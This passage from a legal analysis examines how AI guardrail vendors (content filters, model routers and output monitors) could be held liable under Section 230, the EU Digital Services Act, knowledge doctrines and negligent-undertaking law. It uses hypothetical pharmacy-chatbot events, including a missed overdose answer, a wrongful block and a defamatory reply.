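A router operator that quietly removed a competitor's model from its pool would resemble the browser company in Fisher's example. It could argue that a model is software, and that both *Zango* and *Enigma* treated software as material that a company may block. But it would have to explain why the model was objectionable, and a higher price or a lower commission would hardly qualify.

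### Harm from what the filter lets through

Subsection (c)(2) protects a company from liability "on account of" restricting access. On its face, this covers the customer's complaint in event B that the filter blocked something, but not the hospitalised customer's complaint in event A that the filter failed to block something.

The vendor might argue that (B) covers supplying a weak filter, since that is still an action that makes a filter available. The wording just about allows this, but the customer was injured by the absence of a restriction and isn't objecting to anyone's attempt to impose one. In *Zango*, Judge Fisher quoted another court's doubt that a law limiting liability to the creators of offensive material should defeat claims by the victims of wrongdoing. That doubt would count heavily against the vendor in event A.

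The vendor would therefore need subsection (c)(1), which bars treating a company as the publisher of someone else's information. Congress used that rule to overturn *Stratton Oakmont*, a dispute about posts that a moderator had missed. But (c)(1) protects a company only if the information came from another content provider, whereas (c)(2) covers "material" regardless of who wrote it. Uncertainty about who legally authored an AI answer therefore matters much more in event A than in event B.

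Recent decisions considerably help a vendor that can show the answer came from someone else. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit repeated that (c)(1) bars a claim based on a duty to monitor third-party content. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit applied (c)(1) to a Texas law that required social media companies to prevent known minors from seeing several kinds of harmful content, including material that promotes self-harm. It held that Section 230 overrode the requirement to monitor and filter. A claim that the filter vendor should have caught the overdose answer resembles a claim that it should have monitored better.

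But the customer can reasonably reply that Meta and the companies in the Texas case were resisting a duty that the law would impose, while the filter vendor chose to sell the pharmacy monitoring. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes an Illinois appeal decision from December 2025 that supports this distinction. A family sued Care.com, which helps parents find carers, after hiring a nanny who allegedly had a history of child abuse and injured their baby. The company had advertised background checks. The court held that (c)(1) didn't bar the claims, because Care.com had created the duty through its promises and its decision to run the checks.

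Taken too far, that reasoning would make vendors liable for everything their filters missed simply because they sold them, and companies would again be safer not filtering, as they were after *Stratton Oakmont*. The Illinois court relied on specific statements about what Care.com's checks involved, and distinguished a case about a vaguer statement. A vendor that promised to compare every dose with the leaflet would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that offered general screening for harmful content. The family had also received Care.com's promises directly, whereas the vendor made its promises to the pharmacy, and the hospitalised customer may never have seen them.

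A safety label could count as the vendor's own statement to the customer. Goldman also describes a woman who sued the tour-booking company Viator after a falling branch injured her on a tour. Viator had given the tour a "Badge of Excellence", and the judge refused to dismiss the case, partly because the badge could be Viator's own contribution to the listing. If the pharmacy's chatbot displayed "Safety checked" and the vendor's name under each answer, the customer could sue over that statement.

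In August 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island denied Section 230 protection to Tip411, a service that passes anonymous tips to the police, because it didn't review or filter them and so wasn't acting as a publisher. If other courts followed that ruling, they would reverse the moderator's dilemma, because a router that never screens messages could have less protection than a filter that does. Goldman calls the decision clearly wrong, since publishers also decide what to leave alone. He seems right, because the statute's definition of an interactive computer service includes companies that only provide internet access.

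In event A, (c)(1) may well defeat a claim that the vendor should have monitored better, but it protects less against a claim based on a specific promise. The protection against monitoring claims may not last. Part of the Appeal's *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?* reports that three Ninth Circuit judges applied (c)(1) in favour of Facebook in *Doe v. Meta* (2026), and that all three then urged a larger panel of their court to narrow it. For the moment, a vendor's protection is more certain for wrongful blocks than for misses, so the vendor has some reason to err towards blocking.

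### Voluntary screening under the Digital Services Act

Article 7 of the DSA is the EU's answer to the moderator's dilemma. A company does not lose the liability exemption for conduits, caches or hosts "solely because" it searches for and removes illegal content on its own initiative, as long as it acts diligently and in good faith. Article 7 also protects measures a company takes to comply with the law. According to Recital 26, in the DSA's preamble, courts should not consider such efforts when deciding whether the company is neutral.

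The diligence requirement makes this rule more demanding than paragraph (B) in the United States. Under the recital, companies should guard against removing lawful content and, if they use automated tools, take reasonable steps to keep errors as low as possible. A vendor that never measured how often its filter wrongly blocks content could have trouble showing that it was diligent.

The conduit exemption is unavailable to a company that selects the information it transmits, but Article 7 helps the vendor of a proxy filter argue that blocking illegal messages isn't the kind of selection that disqualifies it. That argument should cover a filter looking for defamation in event C. It is less useful in event A, because advice can be false and dangerous without being illegal, and in event B, because the question was plainly lawful. Commercial filters also block plenty of lawful content, such as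 swearing or off-topic questions, and Article 7 doesn't mention such screening. The company in *Coyote System* likewise dropped traffic reports because it couldn't confirm them, not because it was looking for illegal content.

The word "solely" also limits the article to preserving an exemption that a company would otherwise have, so the article can't help a router that never qualified for one. And because the exemptions concern information that a company carries or stores, they are no defence to a customer's complaint about information the company blocked. European law has no general equivalent of (c)(2), so the vendor in event B would have to defend itself under its contract and ordinary national liability law.

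### An immunity that may not prevent a trial

A judge may wrongly reject a vendor's good Section 230 defence, and *California v. Meta*, decided on 10 August 2026, made that mistake much more expensive for the defendant. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook, Instagram and other platforms had addicted young people or failed to protect them. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed immediately.

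American federal courts usually allow one appeal, after the final judgment. A narrow exception covers a ruling that conclusively settles an important issue separate from the merits, if an appeal after trial could not effectively correct it. Meta argued that Section 230 gives companies immunity from suit, meaning a right not to go through the case at all, and that an appeal after trial would come too late to protect that right.

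The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability. A company that wrongly loses the defence can have the judgment reversed later, so it must wait for a final judgment before appealing. Meta cited the statute's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges read this as a rule about which law prevails, and observed that Congress is explicit when it wants to grant immunity from suit. They also found that the other two conditions for an immediate appeal weren't met, since the trial judge had left the question open and the defence depended on the details of each claim. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about immediate appeals in 2016.

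Meta's dispute was about (c)(1), but the court described its holding as applying to Section 230 as a whole. The reasoning fits (c)(2) at least as well, because that subsection says only that a company shall not be "held liable".

In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises the decision. She points out that in *Roommates.com* a larger panel of the same court said that Section 230 should save websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The new opinion cites *Roommates.com* several times but does not discuss that passage. It explains that the court's earlier descriptions of the immunity weren't binding because none of those cases had decided whether a company could appeal at once. That is a fair answer on precedent, but it doesn't address Cope's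 practical point that Meta can afford years of litigation and smaller companies often can't.

Some ways around the rule remain. A trial judge can permit an early appeal, but the judge refused when Meta asked for this earlier in the litigation. Even if the trial judge agrees, the appeals court can still decline to hear the appeal, as the Ninth Circuit did with a Section 230 appeal in a gambling app case that Goldman describes. State courts can follow their own procedures. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the top court in Massachusetts allowed Meta an immediate appeal in April, though Meta then lost it.

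The rule also favours plaintiffs. If a trial judge accepts the defence and dismisses the whole case, the plaintiff can appeal straight away because the case is over. Enigma did that after a judge dismissed its suit against Malwarebytes, and it won the appeal. If the judge rejects the defence, the vendor has to continue through the exchange of documents and perhaps a trial. For a small filter company, settling may cost less than proving it was immune.

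Enigma sued in early 2017, and in June 2024 the trial judge was still deciding whether its complaint could go forward. Goldman argues in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that the prospect of such a long lawsuit encourages vendors to approve doubtful software instead of blocking it. An AI filter vendor sued by a competitor over wrongful blocks could face the same pressure, and might have to hand over its test results and the reasons for its thresholds before an appeals court considered whether Section 230 protected it.

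## What counts as knowledge for a filter, router or monitor

When no immunity applies, a company's liability for another person's wrong often depends on what the company knew. This test is hard to apply to guardrail companies because their software processes every message, but their employees read almost none of them. Courts developed the rules on knowledge in cases about social networks, internet providers and video sites.

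### From general awareness to intent

General awareness means knowing that wrongdoing happens somewhere on a service, without knowing where. The filter vendor in event C has it if its staff know that chatbots sometimes defame people. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a company because it should have known. The vendor might have had it if its dashboard had shown dozens of fraud accusations against the same shop and a careful company would have looked into them.

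Wilful blindness is the deliberate avoidance of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The defendant had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. A court could similarly treat a vendor as if it had known about a problem if it strongly suspected the problem and told its staff not to open the logs.

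Actual knowledge is awareness of a specific unlawful item or act. An employee has it after reading the accusation along with proof that it is false. Intent goes beyond knowledge. The clearest example would be a vendor that let the accusation through because it wanted the rival to lose customers. The law also sometimes infers intent when people act knowing that harm is substantially certain to result.

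How much knowledge a claimant has to prove depends on the claim. In negligence, it is usually enough that a careful company would have foreseen the risk. A claimant who alleges that the company helped somebody else commit a wrong has to prove much more.

### Helping a wrongdoer under American law

In 2017 an attacker acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies had known for years that ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money, and had removed too little of its material. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim (Justia's summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023)).

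The judges applied an older three-part test. Someone must have committed a wrong, the defendant must have been generally aware of its role in unlawful activity, and it must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. The family satisfied the first two parts but failed on the third. The sites had given ISIS no special treatment, their recommendation algorithms worked the same way for all content, and nobody alleged that the attacker had used the sites to plan the attack. The family complained mostly about a failure to act, so the court required strong proof of both assistance and a guilty state of mind. It also found that communication services have no duty to cut off customers they discover using the service for unlawful ends.

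*Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute, but it relies on general common-law principles, which the court used again in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) to reject a claim against gun manufacturers. According to the law firm Akerman, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the *Taamneh* opinion on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects". The platforms in *Taamneh* did little or no screening before users posted, whereas a filter checks every message before anyone sees it, so its vendor is less passive than they were. But the filter checks messages to stop harm, which makes it hard to argue that the vendor was trying to help the harm succeed.

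The U.S. Supreme Court went further in a copyright case, *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox warned subscribers and suspended some of them, and a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. In that time it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox responded that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement reported to it. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

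The Supreme Court held that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. A service provider is liable in such cases only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider either actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, with no other substantial use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough.

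Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another basis for liability. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, an internet provider could serve a customer without being liable even if he said his last provider had cut him off for piracy. Under her approach, Cox was still not liable because it didn't know who was infringing. A notice identified a connection, but not which person in the household, coffee shop or dormitory had used it. Cox also sold access to smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own, and it knew even less about who infringed through those connections.

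Sotomayor's reasoning would be less favorable to guardrail companies than the majority's. A proxy filter receives the exact text of a message, so its vendor can't claim quite the same gap in knowledge. A router's vendor is in a position closer to Cox's. It knows that a question came from the pharmacy's account, but usually not which shopper typed it, and the pharmacy is a middleman much like the smaller internet providers.

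The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that *Cox* will make it harder to sue AI companies and online marketplaces over their users' infringement. That matters to guardrail companies because Section 230 immunity doesn't cover intellectual property claims. But *Cox* is a copyright decision, so it gives the filter vendor no direct defence against the hospitalised customer's negligence claim in event A, which doesn't require intent, or the rival's defamation claim in event C.

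### A revenue-sharing deal in Italy

In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case in which Google lost its exemption as a host because of what it knew. Italy bans gambling advertising. AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, found that a creator had promoted gambling sites on five YouTube channels, and it fined Google €750,000 and ordered the removal of 630 videos. Google argued that it was exempt as a host. But the creator belonged to a programme under which Google shares advertising revenue with channels that meet its conditions. Before accepting a channel, Google looks at the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and details such as titles and descriptions, but not at every video.

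According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Multimedia platforms* (2026), that review gives Google specific knowledge of the essential content of a set of videos, so it can't claim to be a neutral intermediary for them. The Italian court still has to check whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that the channel was about gambling. Under the full judgment, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), it makes no difference whether people or software carried out the review, which matters to companies that use classifiers.

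The judges also said that a host doesn't lose the exemption just because it comes across an illegal video by chance, receives a report of one, or runs tools to detect illegal content. Otherwise, the rule that lets a host keep its exemption by promptly removing illegal material would have no purpose. Knowledge from a deal like Google's is different because it shows that the company wasn't a neutral host of those videos to begin with, so it can't keep the exemption by removing them promptly.

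The family in *Taamneh* had also complained that Google reviewed and approved ISIS videos for revenue sharing. The American judges dismissed that part of the claim, partly because the complaint didn't say how much money was involved or what the approved videos contained. They were deciding whether Google had helped to commit a terrorist attack, while the European court was deciding only whether Google could use a special defence.

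*AGCOM* interprets the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, but the DSA keeps the relevant language, and Matheson thinks the same reading may apply to it. For a filter vendor, the ruling is fairly reassuring about routine checks, because the court contrasted Google's review with the standard checks that YouTube applies to every video. It is less reassuring about individual arrangements, because a vendor that studied a large sample of the pharmacy's chats before setting up its filter would learn what the chatbot talks about, and so would a router operator that examined an app's traffic before offering it a share of revenue. By contrast, OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) describe a model that sorts customers' inputs into categories for public rankings. The company doesn't link the categories to an account unless the customer has opted in to logging, so it seems to learn little about any particular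 customer.

### Knowledge and notices under the DSA

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a host from liability as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge, it keeps the exemption only if it acts quickly to remove the material or disable access to it. The test for damages is close to constructive knowledge. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice asked whether a diligent business should have recognised the illegality from the facts it had.

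Hosts usually gain this knowledge from notices. Under Article 16, hosts must let people submit notices that explain why the content is illegal, give its exact electronic location (normally a web address), state the sender's name and email address, and confirm that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate. Notices about child sexual abuse can be anonymous. A notice gives the host actual knowledge of a specific item only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

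Article 8, as printed in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, bars governments and courts from imposing a "general obligation to monitor" on intermediaries or making them actively look for signs of illegal activity. A court can still order a host to end or prevent a particular infringement, and Matheson notes that automatically blocking material already identified as illegal, or its equivalent, isn't general monitoring. Article 8 also doesn't stop a filter vendor from promising a customer that it will check every message, which is what the pharmacy pays for.

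### Is a score of 0.7 knowledge?

No court seems to have decided whether a classifier's score counts as knowledge. At the pharmacy, treating the score as knowledge would give odd results, because the harmless question scored 0.7 and the dangerous answer scored 0.15.

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand shows a real risk of self-harm, and the filter flags 90 percent of those messages and 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8 percent, would be correct. The vendor would have general awareness, because it could be almost certain that some flags were real cases but couldn't tell which ones without reading the messages. The gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson* were in a similar position. The court had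 little doubt that they knew of some unlawful sales, but the complaint did not show that they knew which dealers were responsible.

A court might consider what the software's makers knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known to decide who knew about the mistake. Under that approach, a filter's engineers know about the kinds of harm they designed it to catch, but not about a false claim that a model invented months later. *AGCOM* is less favourable to companies, because Google's automated review counted as a source of Google's own knowledge. However, that review was meant to identify what a channel was about, and a filter's score between 0 and 1 provides far less information.

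Scores are more likely to matter as evidence that a company should have known. Suppose the filter had given the accusation in event C a score of 0.9, and the pharmacy had set it to flag such replies without blocking them. The log would then contain a warning and show that the reply was sent anyway. If the filter had flagged the same accusation fifty times, a judge applying the diligent-business test would probably ask why nobody had checked the log. That failure could count against the pharmacy, the vendor or both, depending on who could see the log and whose job it was to check it.

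### An alert that nobody opened

A pension case, *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), is a fairly direct American precedent on unread warnings. An employee had received documents about his retirement plan's investments but said he didn't remember reading them. The time limit for his claim depended on when he gained "actual knowledge". The Supreme Court held unanimously that receiving the documents wasn't enough, and that he must have become aware of their contents. It added that records showing he had viewed the documents could help prove awareness, and it left room for arguments about wilful blindness.

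By the same reasoning, an unread alert in the pharmacy's queue isn't actual knowledge. It could still count against the pharmacy in a negligence case or under the European test for damages, since a diligent business reads at least some of the warnings it pays for. A reviewer who is behind on 1,089 flags may be careless or just overworked. A manager who finds that alerts about the rival shop are usually right, and then switches them off, looks much more like the company that hid its copying from its lawyer.

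### Is the monitor's knowledge also the pharmacy's?

American agency law often treats a company as knowing what its agent knows, if the information matters to the agent's duties. An agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under its control. If an analyst at the monitoring vendor reads the accusation and the vendor's job is to report such accusations to the pharmacy, the rival can argue that the pharmacy knew at that moment, even if the email ended up in a spam folder. The pharmacy would reply that the vendor runs its own service for many customers and isn't under the pharmacy's control. That reply would be stronger if the vendor only supplied dashboard software and employed nobody to read the logs.

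One exception is information that the agent must keep confidential. Suppose the analyst learns from another customer's logs that the cheap model gets painkiller doses wrong. If the vendor owes that customer confidentiality, the law won't treat the pharmacy as knowing this. But the vendor knows, and if the pharmacy's customer later ends up in hospital, the vendor may have to explain why it didn't at least send a general warning about the model.

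Knowledge doesn't automatically pass from the pharmacy to its suppliers. The filter vendor doesn't know about a complaint in the pharmacy's inbox until somebody forwards it. If the pharmacy has turned on a privacy setting that removes the text from the monitor's copy, the monitor's staff can't learn from the logs what the chatbot said.

### A notice to a company with nothing to delete

In event C, the rival's letter reaches the filter vendor. Suppose the rival names the pharmacy's chatbot, attaches a screenshot and says that the claim of fraud is false. The letter is a weak DSA notice because the reply appeared in one shopper's private chat and has no web address, and because the vendor can't tell from the letter whether the shop committed fraud. A court judgment clearing the shop would make that much easier to tell.

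The letter may not be a DSA notice, because Article 16 applies only to hosts, and a filter that keeps no text isn't a host. If the filter's vendor counts as a conduit, the letter wouldn't end its exemption from liability, because Article 4 doesn't make the exemption depend on what the vendor knows. A court could still order the vendor to prevent a repetition.

Since there is nothing to take down, the vendor can help the rival only by blocking future replies, and a good rule for that is hard to write. A rule against the exact sentence will probably fail, because the model may word the claim differently next time. A rule against any reply containing the shop's name and the word "fraud" would also block a reply saying that a court had cleared the shop. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed orders that cover equivalent statements, but only if the host can find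 them without an independent assessment. A filter might be able to do that for close paraphrases of the accusation, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a repeated libel from a news report about it.

Under the DSA's preamble, requests should generally go to the company that can act against the specific item, to limit the effect on lawful content. Here the pharmacy seems a better choice than the filter vendor because it can correct the chatbot's instructions and knows which model provider to contact. The vendor's most sensible response is probably to forward the letter, offer the pharmacy a narrow rule and record both steps.

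The monitor may hold a copy of the accusation, but deleting it wouldn't undo the harm and might destroy evidence that the rival needs. A gateway could delete a reply it had saved for reuse. OpenRouter's terms let the company investigate and end a customer's access if it receives a report from a user, content owner or model about content that breaks the rules, but closing the pharmacy's whole account over one false sentence would be drastic.

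In the United States, the rival's letter may not affect the vendor's liability. In *Zeran v. America Online*, an early Section 230 decision, a man had repeatedly told AOL about false posts, and the court refused to make notice an exception to the immunity. But the vendor would lose that protection if a judge decided that an AI answer did not come from another content provider. Under the common law of defamation, which would then apply, a company that only passes on someone else's statement is generally liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the statement is defamatory. The letter would then be some of the most important evidence in the case, because it would bear on what the vendor knew.

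### The advantage of not looking

Rules based on knowledge can leave a company that investigates worse off than one that doesn't. A vendor that logs and reviews its filter's mistakes creates evidence for the next claimant, while a competitor that keeps no records can say it didn't know about its own. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan makes a related argument about the developers of the most advanced models. He defends negligence law as the main basis for their liability, but expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He calls this effect partly perverse because society relies heavily on them to discover those risks.

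He proposes regulation that applies before anything goes wrong, with public bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate. If every vendor must test its filter and review a sample of its errors, it gains nothing by staying ignorant, because failing to look is itself a breach. Constructive knowledge also gives vendors some reason to look, but courts apply it only after an injury, and only if a judge agrees that a careful company would have looked.

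*Cox* removes the penalty for looking in a different way, by making knowledge alone insufficient for liability. An internet provider can now read every notice without much risk, but, as Justice Sotomayor objected, it also has little reason to act on any of them. Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbour if they adopted a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers, and Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing under the majority's rule. For harms like the overdose in event A, a duty to look seems the better solution, because the *Cox* rule protects the company but not the patient. The duty would need limits, because reading every pharmacy customer's questions would seriously invade their privacy, and in Europe Article 8 rules out a general monitoring duty for any company that qualifies as an intermediary.

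Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code already requires an online provider to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse, once the provider has actual knowledge of it. The provider doesn't have to search for such material, partly because courts might treat a scan ordered by the government as a government search, which normally needs a warrant under the Constitution. In its *Acceptable Use Policy and Prohibited Content*, C4ADS, a small organisation with a user database, disclaims any obligation to monitor what users upload but promises to report such material once it has actual knowledge of it.

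OpenRouter added similar language when it began letting customers store files. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates the new terms to 31 August. The terms allow but do not require OpenRouter to screen inputs and files, and they state that this does not limit the company's own legal obligation to report. A router can therefore have its own duty to report under this law even though it neither wrote the material nor runs the model.

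This duty avoids some of the problems with other knowledge rules because it tells the company what to do. A provider that finds the material can meet the duty by sending a report, and it doesn't have to prove a crime first, since the material need only be "apparent". But a provider that never scans will rarely have anything to report, so providers still benefit from not knowing.

The duty also depends on what kind of tool produced the warning. Software that looks for known material typically compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images that people have already identified, so a match is strong evidence. Classifiers for new material only estimate likelihood. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a Google tool that gives images and videos a higher priority for review the more likely they are to contain abuse. Under an actual-knowledge rule, the duty to report most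 clearly begins when a reviewer looks at the file. OpenRouter's terms also allow an uploaded file to be scanned after it has gone to the model provider, so the provider may have processed the file before anyone at OpenRouter learns what it contains.

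## Liability when a guardrail fails to stop harm

The customer who followed the chatbot's overdose advice in event A could sue the filter vendor for negligence or claim that the filter was a defective product. In the United States she might also have to overcome a Section 230 defense, which is easier if she complains about the vendor's own promises or design. Both claims would rest mostly on analogies with cases about alarms, safety inspections, data breaches and chatbots.

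### Taking on a protective task

American law doesn't usually require a company to protect strangers from harm that somebody else causes. But a company that takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly can be liable for negligent undertaking. Many state courts follow section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The rule, which the Kansas Court of Appeals quotes in *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, applies to anyone who provides a service to one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect another. The service can be paid or free, but the harm must be physical, so the rule could help the hospitalised customer but not the rival shop in event C.

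The customer would have to show that the filter was this kind of service. Many companies buy filters to stop their chatbots from swearing or talking about politics, which protects the company's reputation more than anyone's health. The vendor's sales pages would be useful evidence. The customer would then have to meet at least one of three conditions.

One condition is that the vendor's carelessness increased the risk of harm. Many courts compare the risk with what it would have been if the vendor had never taken on the task. Most failures to block harmful output don't meet this condition, because the customer would have read the same overdose advice without a filter. A filter that deleted "ask a pharmacist first" from an answer would easily meet it.

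Another argument is that the vendor took over a duty the pharmacy owed her. A pharmacy that answers questions about doses presumably has to take care over the answers. A vendor hasn't obviously taken over that duty if it returns a score and leaves the decision to the pharmacy, but it would find this much harder to deny if it had contracted to check every dose against the leaflet.

The last condition is reliance, and it is probably her best chance. She didn't know the filter existed, so she can't have relied on it, but the pharmacy's reliance is enough if it led to the injury. For example, the pharmacy may have stopped paying a pharmacist to review the chatbot's answers once it had the filter. In *Beury v. Hicks*, a woman testified that she had told a company's tree trimmers she was worried about an elm. She was told not to worry, and that the company would check the tree the following summer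 if it didn't come into leaf. After an accident, the case went to a jury on the reliance condition. A pharmacy that reported strange doses to its vendor and got a similar reassurance would be in much the same position.

If the customer had installed a filter on her own phone, a related rule, Section 323, would apply. It covers harm to the person who receives the service, and *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream* lists only increased risk and reliance as the rule's conditions.

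The scope of the task matters under both rules. Security Sales & Integration's *Limit Your Exposure to Risk by Prioritizing These Legal Provisions* describes a claim against the alarm company ADT after a robbery. ADT's contract covered the store only when it was closed and empty, but the robbers came while employees were inside, so the plaintiffs turned to section 324A. The filter vendor could similarly argue that, if its filter covered only categories such as hate and violence, it never undertook to check doses.

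### Alarms, inspectors and certifiers

Courts have disagreed about how far a protective company's duty extends beyond its client. In *Scott & Fetzer v. Montgomery Ward* (1986), the Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on section 324A in holding that an alarm company owed a duty to third persons. But the Illinois Appellate Court later rejected a claim over a January 2014 factory fire that caused about $2 million of property damage. It held that a contractor that had agreed to provide fire suppression services to one company owed no duty to a sister company with property in the same building. The Tennessee Court of Appeals also found that an alarm company had no duty to protect or warn a tenant.

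Some courts limit liability to the contract even when the client is the one suing. SDM, a security industry trade magazine, reports a case in which an alarm company failed to replace a defective smoke detector. The court agreed that the company had broken its contract but knew of no legal theory for imposing a wider "social duty" on it.

Florida's courts have been more generous. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2008) cited earlier claims over careless safety inspections of a hotel and a workplace. It also cited *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), in which a truck killed a boy walking in the dark near a broken streetlight. The Florida Supreme Court let the family's claim go ahead against the electricity cooperative that had contracted to maintain the light. The cooperative didn't drive the truck, just as the filter vendor didn't write the overdose advice. But people can see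 that a streetlight is out, whereas the pharmacy's customers can't tell whether a filter is working.

An inspector or certifier usually checks a product once or at intervals, while a filter checks every message. In a claim against a county that inspected swimming pools, the Arizona Court of Appeals (1989) found that the county had created a relationship with the claimant by adopting rules that required the county's approval.

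The best-known European example involves the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed the manufacturer's quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records, but had to act once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Ms Schmitt's claim, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

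The certifier's duty is a sensible basis for a filter vendor's duty. The vendor shouldn't have to investigate the pharmacy's AI model before selling the pharmacy a filter, but it should have to respond to reports of wrong doses. The vendor's duty should also account for the fact that every answer passes through its software, which gives it less excuse than a certifier for missing the evidence.

### What Accenture owed Marriott's guests

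Accenture, a consulting and technology company, ran and monitored computer systems for the hotel group Starwood, which Marriott later bought. Hackers spent four years taking data from Starwood's reservation system, and the breach affected at least 383 million guest records. Guests sued Accenture even though they had no contract with it. The US District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss most of their claims (*In re Marriott International, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2020).

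IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the decision as finding that Accenture had an independent duty of care to Marriott's customers. The judge had to assume that the guests' allegations were true, so he decided only that those facts, if proved, would create a duty. He didn't decide whether Accenture had been careless.

Accenture argued that no court had ever held a service provider liable to its client's customers for performing its contract badly. In response, the judge pointed to Accenture's contract with Starwood. According to the guests, Accenture had promised in it to protect the personal information of "guests" and "customers" and to use at least a reasonable standard of care. Accenture was also supposed to identify suspicious activity and send alerts, as the pharmacy's monitoring vendor does.

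The reasoning differed by state. Because the guests had mostly lost time and money, Maryland law required a relationship with Accenture almost as close as a contract. The judge thought naming the guests as a protected group was enough. But Maryland also restricts duties to protect people from third parties, and he held that voluntarily promising data security didn't avoid this restriction. He found the duty in a federal consumer protection law instead. Under Connecticut law, he reasoned from public policy that a duty would encourage Accenture to "up its game". Under Florida law, he accepted that careless security could itself create a foreseeable risk.

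The judge did not apply section 324A. When Accenture pointed out that a Connecticut precedent on that section concerned physical harm, the judge replied that the guests weren't relying on it. The decision still helps the pharmacy's customer, who has a bodily injury and so avoids the special rules on financial loss. It helps her most if the vendor's contract mentions the people who use the chatbot.

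The judge also distinguished two cases in which the defendants had only processed payments and nobody had hired them to protect data. The same distinction separates filters from routers, because the pharmacy hired its filter vendor to stop harmful messages and its router vendor to save money.

Other courts have let similar claims go forward. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) describes a ruling that Accellion, whose file-transfer software allegedly had security flaws, could owe a duty to consumers whose data its clients had handled. WBK's *Litigation Developments* reports a decision under South Carolina law in which the court stressed the cloud provider's control over the data. A filter vendor that sets the threshold would have more trouble denying control than one that leaves every setting to the pharmacy.

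The Accenture ruling didn't lead quickly to compensation. MLex's *Marriott, Accenture get recertification of class claims … reversed* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a federal appeals court reversed an order allowing guests to bring class claims against Accenture and Marriott. The reversal concerned how the guests could sue and didn't change the earlier ruling's reasoning about duty.

### Reasonable care from a filter that misses things

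If the vendor owed the customer a duty, the customer must also prove that the vendor was careless, and a single missed answer doesn't prove that. If a filter catches 95 percent of the 1,000 dangerous answers a chatbot produces each year, about 50 will get through, even if the vendor has done everything a careful company would do. But the vendor knows the filter will miss some, so it can't claim that the injury was unforeseeable.

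The court would therefore look at the decisions behind the filter, especially what the vendor did with its test results. A vendor that found a weakness with decimal points has a good defence if it told the pharmacy and offered a leaflet check, but little defence if it instead kept selling the filter as "healthcare ready".

Alarm companies faced a similar liability problem decades ago, when their systems failed to prevent a loss. Fettner (1984), in *Security System Service*, advised them to set out their responsibilities in the contract and state that they don't insure the customer's property. Fettner also warned that such wording wouldn't protect an installer from liability for its own negligence.

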